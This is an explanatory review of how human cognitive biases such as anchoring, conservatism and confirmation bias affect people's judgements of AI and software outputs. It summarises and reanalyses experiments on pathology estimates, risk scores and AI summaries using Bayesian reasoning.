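# Cognitive biases in how people judge machine-generated reports: anchoring, conservatism, confirmation, availability and the illusion of pattern

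## What are the five biases, and how can we tell that a reader of a machine report is biased?

A cognitive bias is a tendency to make errors of judgement in the same direction, whereas carelessness produces errors in both directions. Psychologists have catalogued such biases since the early 1970s. Since then, it has become routine for people to decide how far to believe an estimate, summary, alert, answer or recommendation produced by software. The term *machine report* covers all of these outputs. Five biases affect how people judge them: anchoring, conservatism, confirmation bias, availability, and apophenia, or the illusion of pattern. These are biases in the human reader and are separate from any faults in the software.

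In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers each check ten figures attributed to an AI. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse-gas emissions from a company's report, with a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scope 3 means indirect emissions along a company's value chain.) Workers could accept the figure or mark it wrong, in which case some also had to type in the right one. The researchers had in fact written the figures by hand to control where the errors fell, and modelled the errors on ones that a language model had made in earlier work.

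Only the last seven tables counted toward the score, and four of them contained a wrong figure. Workers judged about two thirds of the seven correctly, not far above the 57% they would have scored by marking every figure as wrong. They caught 82% of the figures with errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or row. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. In one further table the figure was correct, but workers had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognize this, and only 21% answered correctly.

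A worker who accepts the wrong figure of 533 may have let it influence how she read the table, or looked only for a cell that matched it. She may not have known the rule, or may have reasoned sensibly that this sort of software is usually right. She may also have wanted to save effort. Workers who had to supply a replacement marked fewer figures wrong, though it is unclear whether this changed their accuracy. Their raw accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but a regression with controls found no difference. Only some of these reasons are biases, and we can't tell from her answer which of them led her to it.

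### Five biases and two patterns of behaviour

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it more than its worth as evidence justifies. De Brito Duarte and Campos point out in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that even a randomly assigned number can shift people's estimates. Any such shift is bias, because a random number provides no evidence. But a reader who moves towards a figure from a competent program may be right to do so, since that figure is some evidence.

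Conservatism means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. A reader who first guesses 30, learns that a very reliable program puts the answer at 50, and settles on 34 is conservative. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, apply the word to people who stick to their own first judgement after seeing the machine's. They class this as a kind of anchoring, with the person's own answer as the anchor. The two meanings overlap, and the reader who settles on 34 fits both.

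A person shows confirmation bias when she seeks, interprets and remembers evidence in ways that favour what she already believes. For example, a reader who suspects a company of hiding its emissions might check the program's low figure line by line but accept the high one without checking it.

Availability is the habit of judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) note in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* that it is a shortcut rather than a bias in itself, because it misleads only when ease of recall is a poor guide to frequency. For example, one memorably absurd figure can leave people thinking that a program fails often, regardless of how often it actually fails.

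Apophenia is seeing a meaningful pattern or connection in data that chance explains. If a program's last three mistakes all concerned Swiss companies, a reader may conclude that it cannot handle Swiss reports. With only three mistakes, she could easily have found some feature they shared.

Two other terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion, often appear alongside these biases, but they describe what people do without specifying the cause. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Romeo and Conti divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human judge to an algorithm that is at least as accurate, typically after seeing the algorithm err. In three of the experiments that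 Romeo and Conti collected, researchers looked for automation bias but concluded that confirmation bias explained the behaviour better, because people took advice that matched what they already thought and doubted the rest.

People's opinion of a machine can also differ from how much they rely on it. In one experiment in the same review, radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but still relied on it. The terms for the behaviour alone are overreliance, which means following a machine report more than its accuracy justifies, and underreliance, which means following it less than its accuracy justifies.

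### What the reader should have believed

Calling a belief biased presupposes some idea of what the belief ought to have been. The usual standard is the Bayesian benchmark, the belief a person would hold after applying Bayes' rule correctly to the prior belief and the new evidence. Write H for a claim, such as "the software's figure is right", and E for a piece of evidence, such as "my own reading of the table gave a different figure". The rule is

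$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The probability of the claim given the evidence equals the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, multiplied by the claim's prior probability and divided by the overall probability of seeing that evidence.

Suppose the software gets 80 of every 100 figures right, and the reader, who sometimes misreads tables, disagrees with 10% of the right figures and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 figures, she will disagree with 8 right ones and 16 wrong ones. So when she disagrees with a figure, the chance that it is right is 8 in 24, or one third, and her confidence in it should fall from 80% to 33%. If it falls only to 60%, she is showing conservatism, because she has adjusted her confidence in the right direction but not by enough.

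Whether the reader is biased depends on how accurate the software is. If it is right 98 times in 100, it has about an 86% chance of being right in the same disagreement, and a reader who trusts it over her own judgment is reasoning well. In the emissions experiment, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than most people would expect from a tool in regular use. Workers with ordinary expectations of software had some reason to let figures through, so part of their error rate may reflect a sensible prior belief applied in an unusual test.

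For numerical estimates there is a simpler measure, the weight of advice. A person gives a first estimate, sees the machine's, and gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first two that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{machine} - \text{first}}$$

A person who ignores the machine scores 0 and one who adopts its answer scores 1. If the first estimate is 30, the machine's is 50 and the final one is 40, the weight of advice is (40 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.5. (The emissions experiment yields no such score, because workers saw the software's figure before they had formed one of their own.)

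Is 0.5 too much or too little? That depends on how accurate the two parties are. Suppose that neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, and that the errors are independent, so that knowing how far off the machine is would tell you nothing about how far off the person is. Put weight *w* on the machine and 1 − *w* on the person. The variance of the error in the combined estimate (the average squared error) is then

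$$(1-w)^2\sigma_{\text{human}}^2 + w^2\sigma_{\text{machine}}^2$$

where σ is each party's typical error, in the sense of a standard deviation. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{human}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{human}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{machine}}^2}$$

The best weight on the machine is the human's share of the total error variance: the worse your own guess, the more you should listen. If the errors follow bell curves and the person's first estimate stands in for the prior belief, this is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. (Errors that the person and the machine share would change the formula.)

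Suppose the same reader, whose typical error is 10, reads reports from three machines. Each time, she starts at 30, sees 50 and ends at 40.

| Machine's typical error | Best weight *w** | Best final estimate | Typical error at best weight | Typical error at weight 0.5 | Her move to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 46 | 4.5 | 5.6 | too small |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 7.1 | 7.1 | right |
| 20 | 0.2 | 34 | 8.9 | 11.2 | too large |

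The same shift is therefore conservative in the first row and overreliant in the last. With the accurate machine, moving halfway gives her a typical error of 5.6, which is larger than the 5 she would get by copying its answer. With the poor one, her typical error rises to 11.2, from the 10 she would get by ignoring it.

The formula requires the true error sizes, which readers seldom know. A reader with good grounds for thinking the machine is about as accurate as she is will move halfway towards its estimate. Even if the machine is really twice as good, she has used her information well and just didn't know how accurate it was. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling people the machine's accuracy, or by letting them learn it from feedback, and then averaging many judgements, since a single estimate of 40 could be a fluke.

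Even then, the weight of advice shows only how far people moved. To find out why, an experimenter has to vary the suspected cause and keep the evidence the same. For anchoring, that can mean showing the same figure to one group before they form an opinion and to another group afterwards. The test for confirmation bias needs equally reliable reports, some of which agree with what the reader already thinks. The test for availability needs two programs with the same number of errors, one of which makes more memorable errors. Apophenia is the easiest to test, at least in principle, because the experimenter can show people output that contains only noise and ask what they see in it. Conservatism means only that people changed their opinion too little, so there is no rival explanation to rule out, but finding it doesn't explain why they changed so little.

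### Are mental shortcuts errors at all?

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and attention cannot work everything out, so they use rules of thumb. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built an experimental programme on this idea, most famously in a 1974 paper in *Science*. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history. Tversky and Kahneman gave people problems that logic or probability theory can answer definitively, and recorded how people's answers differed from the correct ones.

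In the best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In one study by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of people still chose the second.

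The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected to this programme, partly because he disputes that there is always a norm of rationality for people to fall short of. The Linda problem shows why someone might doubt that such a norm always exists. Kliegr and colleagues cite experiments by Hertwig and others in which about a quarter of participants took "and" to mean the two groups put together (as in "he invited friends and colleagues"), and on that reading their answer was not an error. Other researchers have disputed that explanation. Kliegr and colleagues also report that such errors become rarer, and sometimes vanish, when the problem is stated in terms of "so many people out of a hundred" instead of probabilities.

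His other reason is that a shortcut may work very well in the environment where people normally use it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked people which of two cities was larger. When participants recognised only one of the two, they nearly always picked that one (the median rate was 93%). This is a good strategy because large cities appear in newspapers more often than small ones. On this view, a bias often arises when people use a sound shortcut in a setting that doesn't suit it.

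Tversky and Kahneman had already accepted part of this in their 1974 paper, where they described the shortcuts as economical and usually effective but prone to systematic, predictable errors. The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Kliegr and colleagues cite a review by Rüdiger Pohl that sorts researchers into three camps. Some see biases as malfunctions, some as faulty by-products of processes that otherwise work, and some as useful adaptations. Pohl reports that most hold the by-product view.

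Kliegr and colleagues argue that mental shortcuts are likely to cause errors when people interpret the output of a learning program, because this task is unlike the simple, automatic ones to which the human mind is adapted. That's a reasonable guess, but evidence in the same review gives some reason to doubt it. People seem to adjust how much they rely on recognition to suit their environment, and people of higher cognitive ability rely on it more where it works and less where it doesn't. Readers of machine reports might learn to do the same if they find out when the machine was wrong.

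The dispute is easier to settle here than in the case of Linda, because we can measure a machine's accuracy. The crudest shortcut is to copy whatever the machine gives. With the accurate machine in the table, copying produces a typical error of 5, compared with 4.5 for perfect weighting, so the shortcut loses very little accuracy and saves all the effort of weighing. With the poor machine, copying produces a typical error of 20, compared with 8.9 for perfect weighting. Whether copying counts as an error therefore depends on the machine.

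### What the reviews cover

Several reviews list biases that may distort how people read machine output. The share of these biases that had been tested on machine output when each review was written varies considerably.

Kliegr and colleagues cover twenty biases that might affect how an analyst reads the rules a learning program extracts from data, such as "if the veil is white and the odour is foul, then the mushroom is poisonous". Their list includes confirmation bias and availability but not anchoring, conservatism or apophenia. All twenty come from older psychology. They write that they found no study focused on machine learning, though they also cite their own user experiments on how people read "and" and neglect base rates and sample sizes. For most of the twenty, they argue by analogy from psychology experiments to analysts reading rules. They acknowledge this and call for experiments.

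Romeo and Conti gathered 35 quantitative experiments on advice from an AI or another automated system, real or simulated. The experiments were published in journals between January 2015 and April 2025 and had 19,774 participants. That total can mislead, because a single study of aeroplane identification supplied 9,000 of the participants, while another study had nine radiologists. Healthcare is the most common subject, with eleven studies.

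These experiments test overreliance on machine advice. Their most common measure is agreement with a wrong recommendation, but as the worker with her 533 showed, a person can agree because of any of several biases, or without being biased at all. The biases that Romeo and Conti say accompany automation bias are anchoring, the search for confirming evidence, and the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. Their list does not include availability or the illusion of pattern.

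In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) review research on explainable AI (XAI), meaning methods that show users why a model gave the output it did. They started from 285 papers and kept 37 that reveal biases in such systems. They found that some explanations reduced a bias and others made one worse. Biases can also affect how researchers design the explanations, they add, and distort the user studies that evaluate them.

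Boonprakong and colleagues' review is the broadest, covering 127 papers on human–computer interaction. They mention that researchers have now named more than 180 cognitive biases, not all supported by a peer-reviewed study, and that some psychologists think most of them are forms of confirmation bias. There is no standard list of the biases that researchers have observed in people using AI assistance; von Felten (2025) was still calling for one in *Beyond Isolation*.

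A bias can also look better supported than it is because reviews cite each other. De Brito Duarte and Campos list availability among the common biases in AI-assisted decisions. They write that users may misjudge how often an AI makes a given suggestion, or find an explanation more plausible because of what they recall. They support the first claim with a conceptual framework for designing explanations, and the second with a paper by Kliegr and colleagues, who took the idea from psychology and did not test it on machine output. Their section on anchoring is better supported because it cites experiments in which people worked with an AI's suggestions.

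## Does seeing the machine's answer first pull a person's own judgement towards it?

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, had people watch a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and secretly rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. People typically estimated 25% if the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% if it had stopped at 65.

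The two estimates were 20 points apart and the two wheel numbers were 55 points apart, which gives a ratio of 20/55, or 0.36. Psychologists call this sort of ratio an anchoring index, following Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995). On the usual scale, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also uses, values near zero mean no anchoring and positive values mean that people's estimates moved towards the number they saw.

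Tversky and Kahneman explained the pull as insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the number in front of her, moves towards more plausible values, and stops too soon. Suppose she thinks anything between 25% and 45% is plausible. If she stops at the first value that seems plausible, she will say 25% when she starts at 10% and 45% when she starts at 65%.

The other main explanation is selective recall, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997. To decide whether the answer is above or below 65%, a person considers whether it could be 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, such as the large number of countries in Africa. Those facts are still fresh when she makes her own estimate, so she guesses high.

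Both processes could affect someone reading a machine report. A pathologist who reads that 60% of the cells in an image are cancerous might start at 60% and make a small correction, or she might notice the cancerous cells more readily than the healthy ones. More time should help if people stop adjusting too soon, but it may do little if the number affects what they recall or notice. In that case, it should matter whether they see the number before or after they look at the facts.

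### When is following a machine reasonable?

A competent program's answer is evidence, unlike the number on a wheel. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that researchers often overlook this difference and describe people as anchored when those people are only using information. Even a quiz question can contain a hint. Someone asked "Was Elvis older or younger than 75 when he died?" may assume that the speaker chose 75 for a reason.

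Starting from a known value is often sensible. Collins gives the example of someone pricing a four-bedroom house who starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. It can also be reasonable to stop adjusting from that value early if the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

How could an experimenter tell anchoring from a sensible response to evidence? Bayes' rule suggests two ways. Write H for a claim, E₁ for the machine's answer and E₂ for everything else the reader sees. The odds on the claim after seeing both are

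$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the same whichever piece of evidence comes first. So if two groups see the same information in different orders and end up with different beliefs, the evidence can't explain the difference (unless the order is itself a clue, as in search results ranked by quality).

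The other way is to give people an answer they know is worthless. Such an answer is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should leave the odds unchanged, and any pull it has on people's judgement is anchoring.

An experimenter can also compare a worthless number with a useful one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does this for language models, with a version of the index that suits quantities with no upper limit:

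$$\text{index}=\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor})-\ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor})-\ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

If the anchors for a river's length are 500 and 5,000 miles and the estimates are 1,500 and 3,000, the index is ln 2/ln 10, or 0.30. The index for informative numbers minus the index for irrelevant ones measures how well the judge tells the two apart. The same calculation would work for human readers. A high index for informative numbers would not be a concern if the index for irrelevant ones was close to zero.

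Most experiments with machine advice have measured only how far people moved towards it, which doesn't separate anchoring from trust.

### Predicting which students will pass

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treated anchoring as what happens when people lack the time to adjust fully, and tested whether more time would reduce it. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts about each student and a recommendation from a simple statistical model.

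The workers first practised on 15 students. As Collins recounts, the researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. Its real accuracy on new cases was about 66%. In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight of its predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case, and those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions.

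That result is what insufficient adjustment predicts, but it is weak evidence. Collins notes that it seems barely significant and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. They also could not observe any adjustment, because they recorded only whether a worker agreed with the model. A worker who moved away from the model's answer in small steps would look the same as one who accepted it unless she saw a clear reason to reject it.

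The workers also had good reason to defer. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the model's. If the model is right 85% of the time, then it will be right and she will be wrong for 34 of every 100 students, and the reverse will be true for 9. So when they disagree, the model has a 79% chance of being right (34 in 43), and she should follow it. At the model's true accuracy of 58%, that chance falls to 48%, and she should narrowly prefer her own answer. If she still followed the model, she would be making the wrong choice because the researchers had misled her about its accuracy.

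In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the model without three useful facts about the students, including study hours, but showed those facts to the workers. They again told workers that the model was 85% accurate, when its accuracy was about 60%. Workers without the model did better than those with it on the cases it got wrong. The researchers took this as a sign of harmful anchoring.

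However, anyone who gives a model any weight will do worse than an unaided person on the cases it gets wrong. Collins points out that workers with the model also did much better on the cases it got right. The researchers tried several time limits, such as giving workers 25 seconds when the model was unsure and 10 when it was confident. In groups where workers followed fewer wrong recommendations, they also followed fewer right ones, so overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

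Collins goes further and argues that people usually give machines too little weight. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues and found that people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The meta-analysis supports his view less strongly, because a team can also do worse by following a bad machine too closely. But his objection to the experiments of Rastogi and colleagues doesn't depend on it.

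### Estimating tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff (25 pathologists, two residents and one other) to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the estimates with a working detection program's figure on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

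To measure the program's pull, the researchers used a normalised form of the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|\text{final}-\text{first}|}{|\text{final}-\text{machine}|+|\text{final}-\text{first}|}$$

The measure runs from 0, for someone who keeps her first estimate, to 1, for someone who adopts the program's. The mean was 0.51, which Rosbach and colleagues describe as moderate anchoring. But they cite research suggesting that moving about halfway towards independent advice is generally rational. By that standard, the pathologists gave the program about the right weight. Their average error also fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

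Some of the 0.51 is also likely to be ordinary inconsistency, because the formula ignores the direction in which people moved. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, and the program's figure is 50%. If she ignores the program two weeks later and estimates 20%, she scores 0.25, although she has moved away from its figure. (The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5.) Pathologists' estimates vary from one occasion to the next on this task, and the study had no second round without the program to measure how much.

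The researchers also ran regressions to estimate how much each pathologist's first estimate and the program's figure contributed to her final estimate.

| Estimates included | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on program's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Program closer to the truth than first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
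| Program further from the truth than first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The last row most suggests a bias, since the program seems to have pulled people towards its answer even when following it made them less accurate. But the pathologists didn't know when the program was wrong. A person who sensibly gives weight to a fairly good adviser will be pulled the wrong way whenever the adviser is further off than she is.

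Regression doesn't remove the problem of inconsistency either. A fresh look at an image and the program's figure both tend to follow the true percentage, so they will resemble each other even if the pathologist never reads the figure. If her errors on the two occasions were unrelated, and the program was about as accurate as she was, the regression would give roughly equal weights to her first estimate and to a program she had ignored completely. (Her errors probably persist to some extent, which would raise the weight on her own estimate.)

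The difference between the last two rows may be partly an illusion for a similar reason. The program is most likely to beat a pathologist's first estimate when that estimate was unusually poor, and a second attempt would then tend to be better even without help. The program probably had some influence on the pathologists, but this design can't show how much.

What about time pressure? The normalised weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference that was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes anchoring worse. Yet the pathologists' unaided estimates were also worse under the countdown, which is a good reason to lean on the program more. If the program was as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, the best weight on it would be 0.50 without the countdown. When her typical error grows from 13.6 to 15.3 and the program's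 stays the same, the best weight becomes

$$\frac{15.3^2}{15.3^2+13.6^2}\approx 0.56$$

The increase of 0.06 matches the increase the researchers observed. This depends on a guess about the program's accuracy, but it shows that the result could occur without bias.

For some purposes, laboratories need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), the pathologist moved from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side, where the program's figure was. In 29 others, the pathologist moved from the wrong side to the correct one, and the program's figure was correct. Although the average error fell, these changes left slightly more estimates on the wrong side of the threshold than before.

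### Risk scores for defendants

COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and some American courts have used its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Researchers gave online workers short profiles of 40 real defendants and asked them to rate each defendant's risk and predict whether he or she would reoffend within two years. Workers were right 54% of the time without the COMPAS score and 51% of the time with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program was right 65% of the time.

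The researchers then showed one group of workers each defendant's score lowered by up to three points, and another group the score raised by up to three, on a scale that ended at 10. Workers who saw the lowered scores rated the risk at 3.88 on average, while those who saw the raised scores rated it at 5.96. The researchers calculated an average anchoring index of 57% and concluded that the scores had biased people's judgements.

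The scores clearly moved people, but Collins's objection applies here too. The profiles described COMPAS as risk-assessment software that uses machine learning, and workers could not have known that the researchers had changed its scores. The real program predicts better than the workers do, so they had reason to move towards the scores they saw. To isolate anchoring, the researchers could have told workers that a random process had produced the scores.

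In a similar 2006 experiment without a machine, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals throw a pair of dice and then choose a prison sentence for a shoplifter. The dice were loaded to give some of them a low number and others a high one. The average sentence was five months after a low throw and eight months after a high one. Dice have no bearing on what a shoplifter deserves, so this shift can't be a response to evidence. It suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from anchoring, and that some of the pull of a risk score could be anchoring too, though the COMPAS experiment doesn't show how much.

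### Moving a summary on the page

A machine summary is harder to compare with the truth than a number is, but researchers can easily change where it appears without changing the information it gives. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Some people also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

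Everyone then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, such as one from harmful to beneficial. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a summary of benefits gave ratings 0.38 points more favourable, and those who saw a summary of harms gave ratings 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The summaries drew only on the results on the page, so they gave people no new facts about milk or fluoride. But a reader who assumes that a summary fairly reflects its sources will take a one-sided summary as a sign that the sources lean that way. That would be a mistake about the summary, but a reasonable one if summaries are usually fair. This explanation also fits the finding that summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who trusted AI more. Trust should matter if people treat a summary as evidence,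 whereas a wheel of fortune affects people even though they have no reason to trust it.

The comparison between the top and the middle of the page is a better test of anchoring because the summary's wording was the same in both places. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that a summary of harms lowered ratings by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle, while a summary of benefits raised them by about 0.45 at the top and 0.30 in the middle. Taken together, the differences between positions are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), although the difference for benefits alone could be. Position had no clear effect on whether people intended to consume the product or on which policies they supported.

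The position of a summary matters somewhat, but that could be because people are more likely to read what is at the top, rather than because of anchoring. People may also assume that a search engine puts its best information first. Anchoring can therefore account for at most the difference in influence between a summary at the top of the page and one in the middle.

### Reading the summary before or after the reviews

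In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed people one thing at a time to keep them from skipping the summaries. They asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Everyone first saw Amazon's product description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. The researchers edited Amazon's own summaries to produce a positive and a negative version of each, and paired these with either positive or negative reviews. After each step, people rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

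On average, the summary moved people's opinion of the product 0.64 points towards its message. The shift was about 0.89 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. Wang and colleagues concluded that people anchor on whatever they see first, and that only the reviews can move them away from that anchor.

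However, these figures measure how far people moved at each step, and even an unbiased person will usually move less at later steps. Suppose a shopper's rating is the average of everything she has read. The product description suggests a rating of 3, while the summary and the reviews each suggest 1. If she reads the summary before the reviews, her rating falls from 3 to 2 after the summary and to 1.7 after the reviews. If she reads the summary after the reviews, it lowers her rating only from 2 to 1.7. The summary changes her rating three times as much when she reads it before the reviews, but her final rating is the same in either order.

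The amount of new information each adds could also explain why the summary might lose influence when read second but the reviews don't. Someone who has just read several reviews may learn little from a summary of them, whereas someone who has read only the summary can still learn a lot from the details in the reviews.

To detect anchoring, we need to compare people's final ratings, and the published results allow a rough estimate. Averaged over both reading orders, reviews that contradicted the summary moved people 0.67 points further than reviews that agreed with it. People who read the reviews first had not yet seen the summary, so the whole difference must come from those who read the summary first. For that half of the participants, the difference was about 1.34 points.

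So when the reviews came second, they cancelled much of the summary's early effect. Reviews that agreed with the summary moved people about 0.67 points less than the reviews' average effect, and reviews that contradicted it moved them about 0.67 points more. That leaves 0.89 − 0.67, or about 0.2 points, of lasting movement towards the summary among people who saw it first, compared with 0.39 among people who saw it last. The difference is too uncertain to show that the summary had more influence on the final opinion when read last, but there is no sign here that it had more when read first.

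Putting the summary first could still matter a great deal on a real website, because many people there will read it and skip the reviews, whereas people in the experiment had to go on to the next step.

They were also poor at noticing what had influenced them. The researchers asked them to rank the sources by how helpful they were, and compared the rankings with how far each source had moved them. In about 28% of all cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had moved them more. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5% of cases. (Helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same thing, so some of these people may have meant that the summary influenced them without being much use.)

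### Seeing a number before or after the facts

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested the effect of order more directly, though their anchors were not machine-generated. They recruited 312 people and analysed the answers of the 289 who passed attention checks. Each person answered eight numerical questions, such as the length of the Mississippi or the number of symphonies that Mozart wrote. Before estimating, half saw an anchor that was clearly too high or too low, followed by some background information, while the other half saw the background first.

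The results are easy to misread, because Wu and colleagues use a different index from the usual one:

$$\text{index}=\frac{|\text{estimate}-\text{anchor}|}{|\text{true value}-\text{anchor}|}$$

A person scores 0 for repeating the anchor and 1 for giving the true value, so a lower score means a stronger pull. This is the reverse of the usual scale. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. With an anchor of 10 and a true value of 50, these scores would correspond to estimates of about 30 and 37.

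People who don't know the answer can land near the anchor by accident and appear anchored on this index. But both groups answered the same questions, so ignorance should have affected them equally, and the difference between 0.51 and 0.68 points to an effect of order. Giving the most weight to the latest information can't explain the difference, since that would have made the anchor stronger when people saw it last.

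The effect may be larger than Wu and colleagues report. They give a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that they had predicted from a mathematical model of sequential processing. But their averages and standard deviations imply a difference of about 0.79, and their test statistic implies about 0.76, both well above that range. If those figures are right, order mattered more than the model predicted.

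This experiment fits both explanations of anchoring. Someone who reads the anchor first may pay more attention to background facts that agree with it, as selective recall suggests. Someone who reads the background first may already have a rough answer in mind, and so not need to start from the anchor and adjust.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues analysed data from 175 people who had to remember either two or six digits while making their estimates. The order mattered more for people remembering six digits and for those who did badly on a separate working-memory test. The difference between the two orders was 0.61 standard deviations for the lowest-scoring third on that test and 0.24 for the highest-scoring third. This suggests that anchoring is stronger when people have less attention to spare, as a reader working through a long queue of alerts might. But the anchors in both experiments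 were obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and a plausible figure from a program that is usually right could have a stronger or weaker effect.

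## Why do people often change their minds too little after a machine report?

In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips to study how people change their minds. One bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other contains the reverse. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag and draws 12 chips from it, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

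A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other one. For a blue chip the ratio is 3/7, so each blue chip cancels out a red one. The coin toss makes the starting odds even, and the odds after 12 chips are

$$\frac{P(\text{mostly red})}{P(\text{mostly blue})}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^{4}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{4}\approx 30$$

Odds of 30 to 1 mean a probability of about 97%, but people typically answered between 70% and 80%. A surplus of one red chip would justify 70%, and a surplus of two would justify 84%, so people reacted to a surplus of four as if it were between one and two. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, summarizes Edwards's conclusion that people's opinions change in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but by too little. Edwards called this conservatism.

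People may change their minds too little after a machine report because they distrust the machine or are attached to an answer they have already given. These reasons explain little in the experiment with bags of poker chips. People there have no reason to distrust the chips, and because a coin toss decides which bag is used, they have no earlier opinion to defend.

### Why people fall short

One explanation is that people misjudge each piece of evidence. A single red chip justifies a probability of 70%, but someone might feel that it means very little. Another possible explanation comes from a 1992 paper, cited by Joaquin, in which Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that people focus too much on how striking the evidence looks and too little on its statistical weight. In Edwards's problem, only the surplus of red chips matters, so 52 reds and 48 blues are exactly as good evidence as eight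 reds and four blues, even though 52 out of 100 looks like almost no evidence.

Another possibility is that people understand what each chip implies but combine the chips badly, averaging the probabilities when they should multiply the odds. With eight chips at 70% and four at 30%, the average is 57%. Averaging alone can't give an answer above 70%, so it can't fully explain answers of 75%, but people who gave those answers may have done something between averaging and multiplying.

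People may also hold roughly the right belief but report a more cautious number because 97% feels rash. Random slips would also lower the average answer, because when the right answer is 97%, a slip can be at most 3 points too high but can be far too low.

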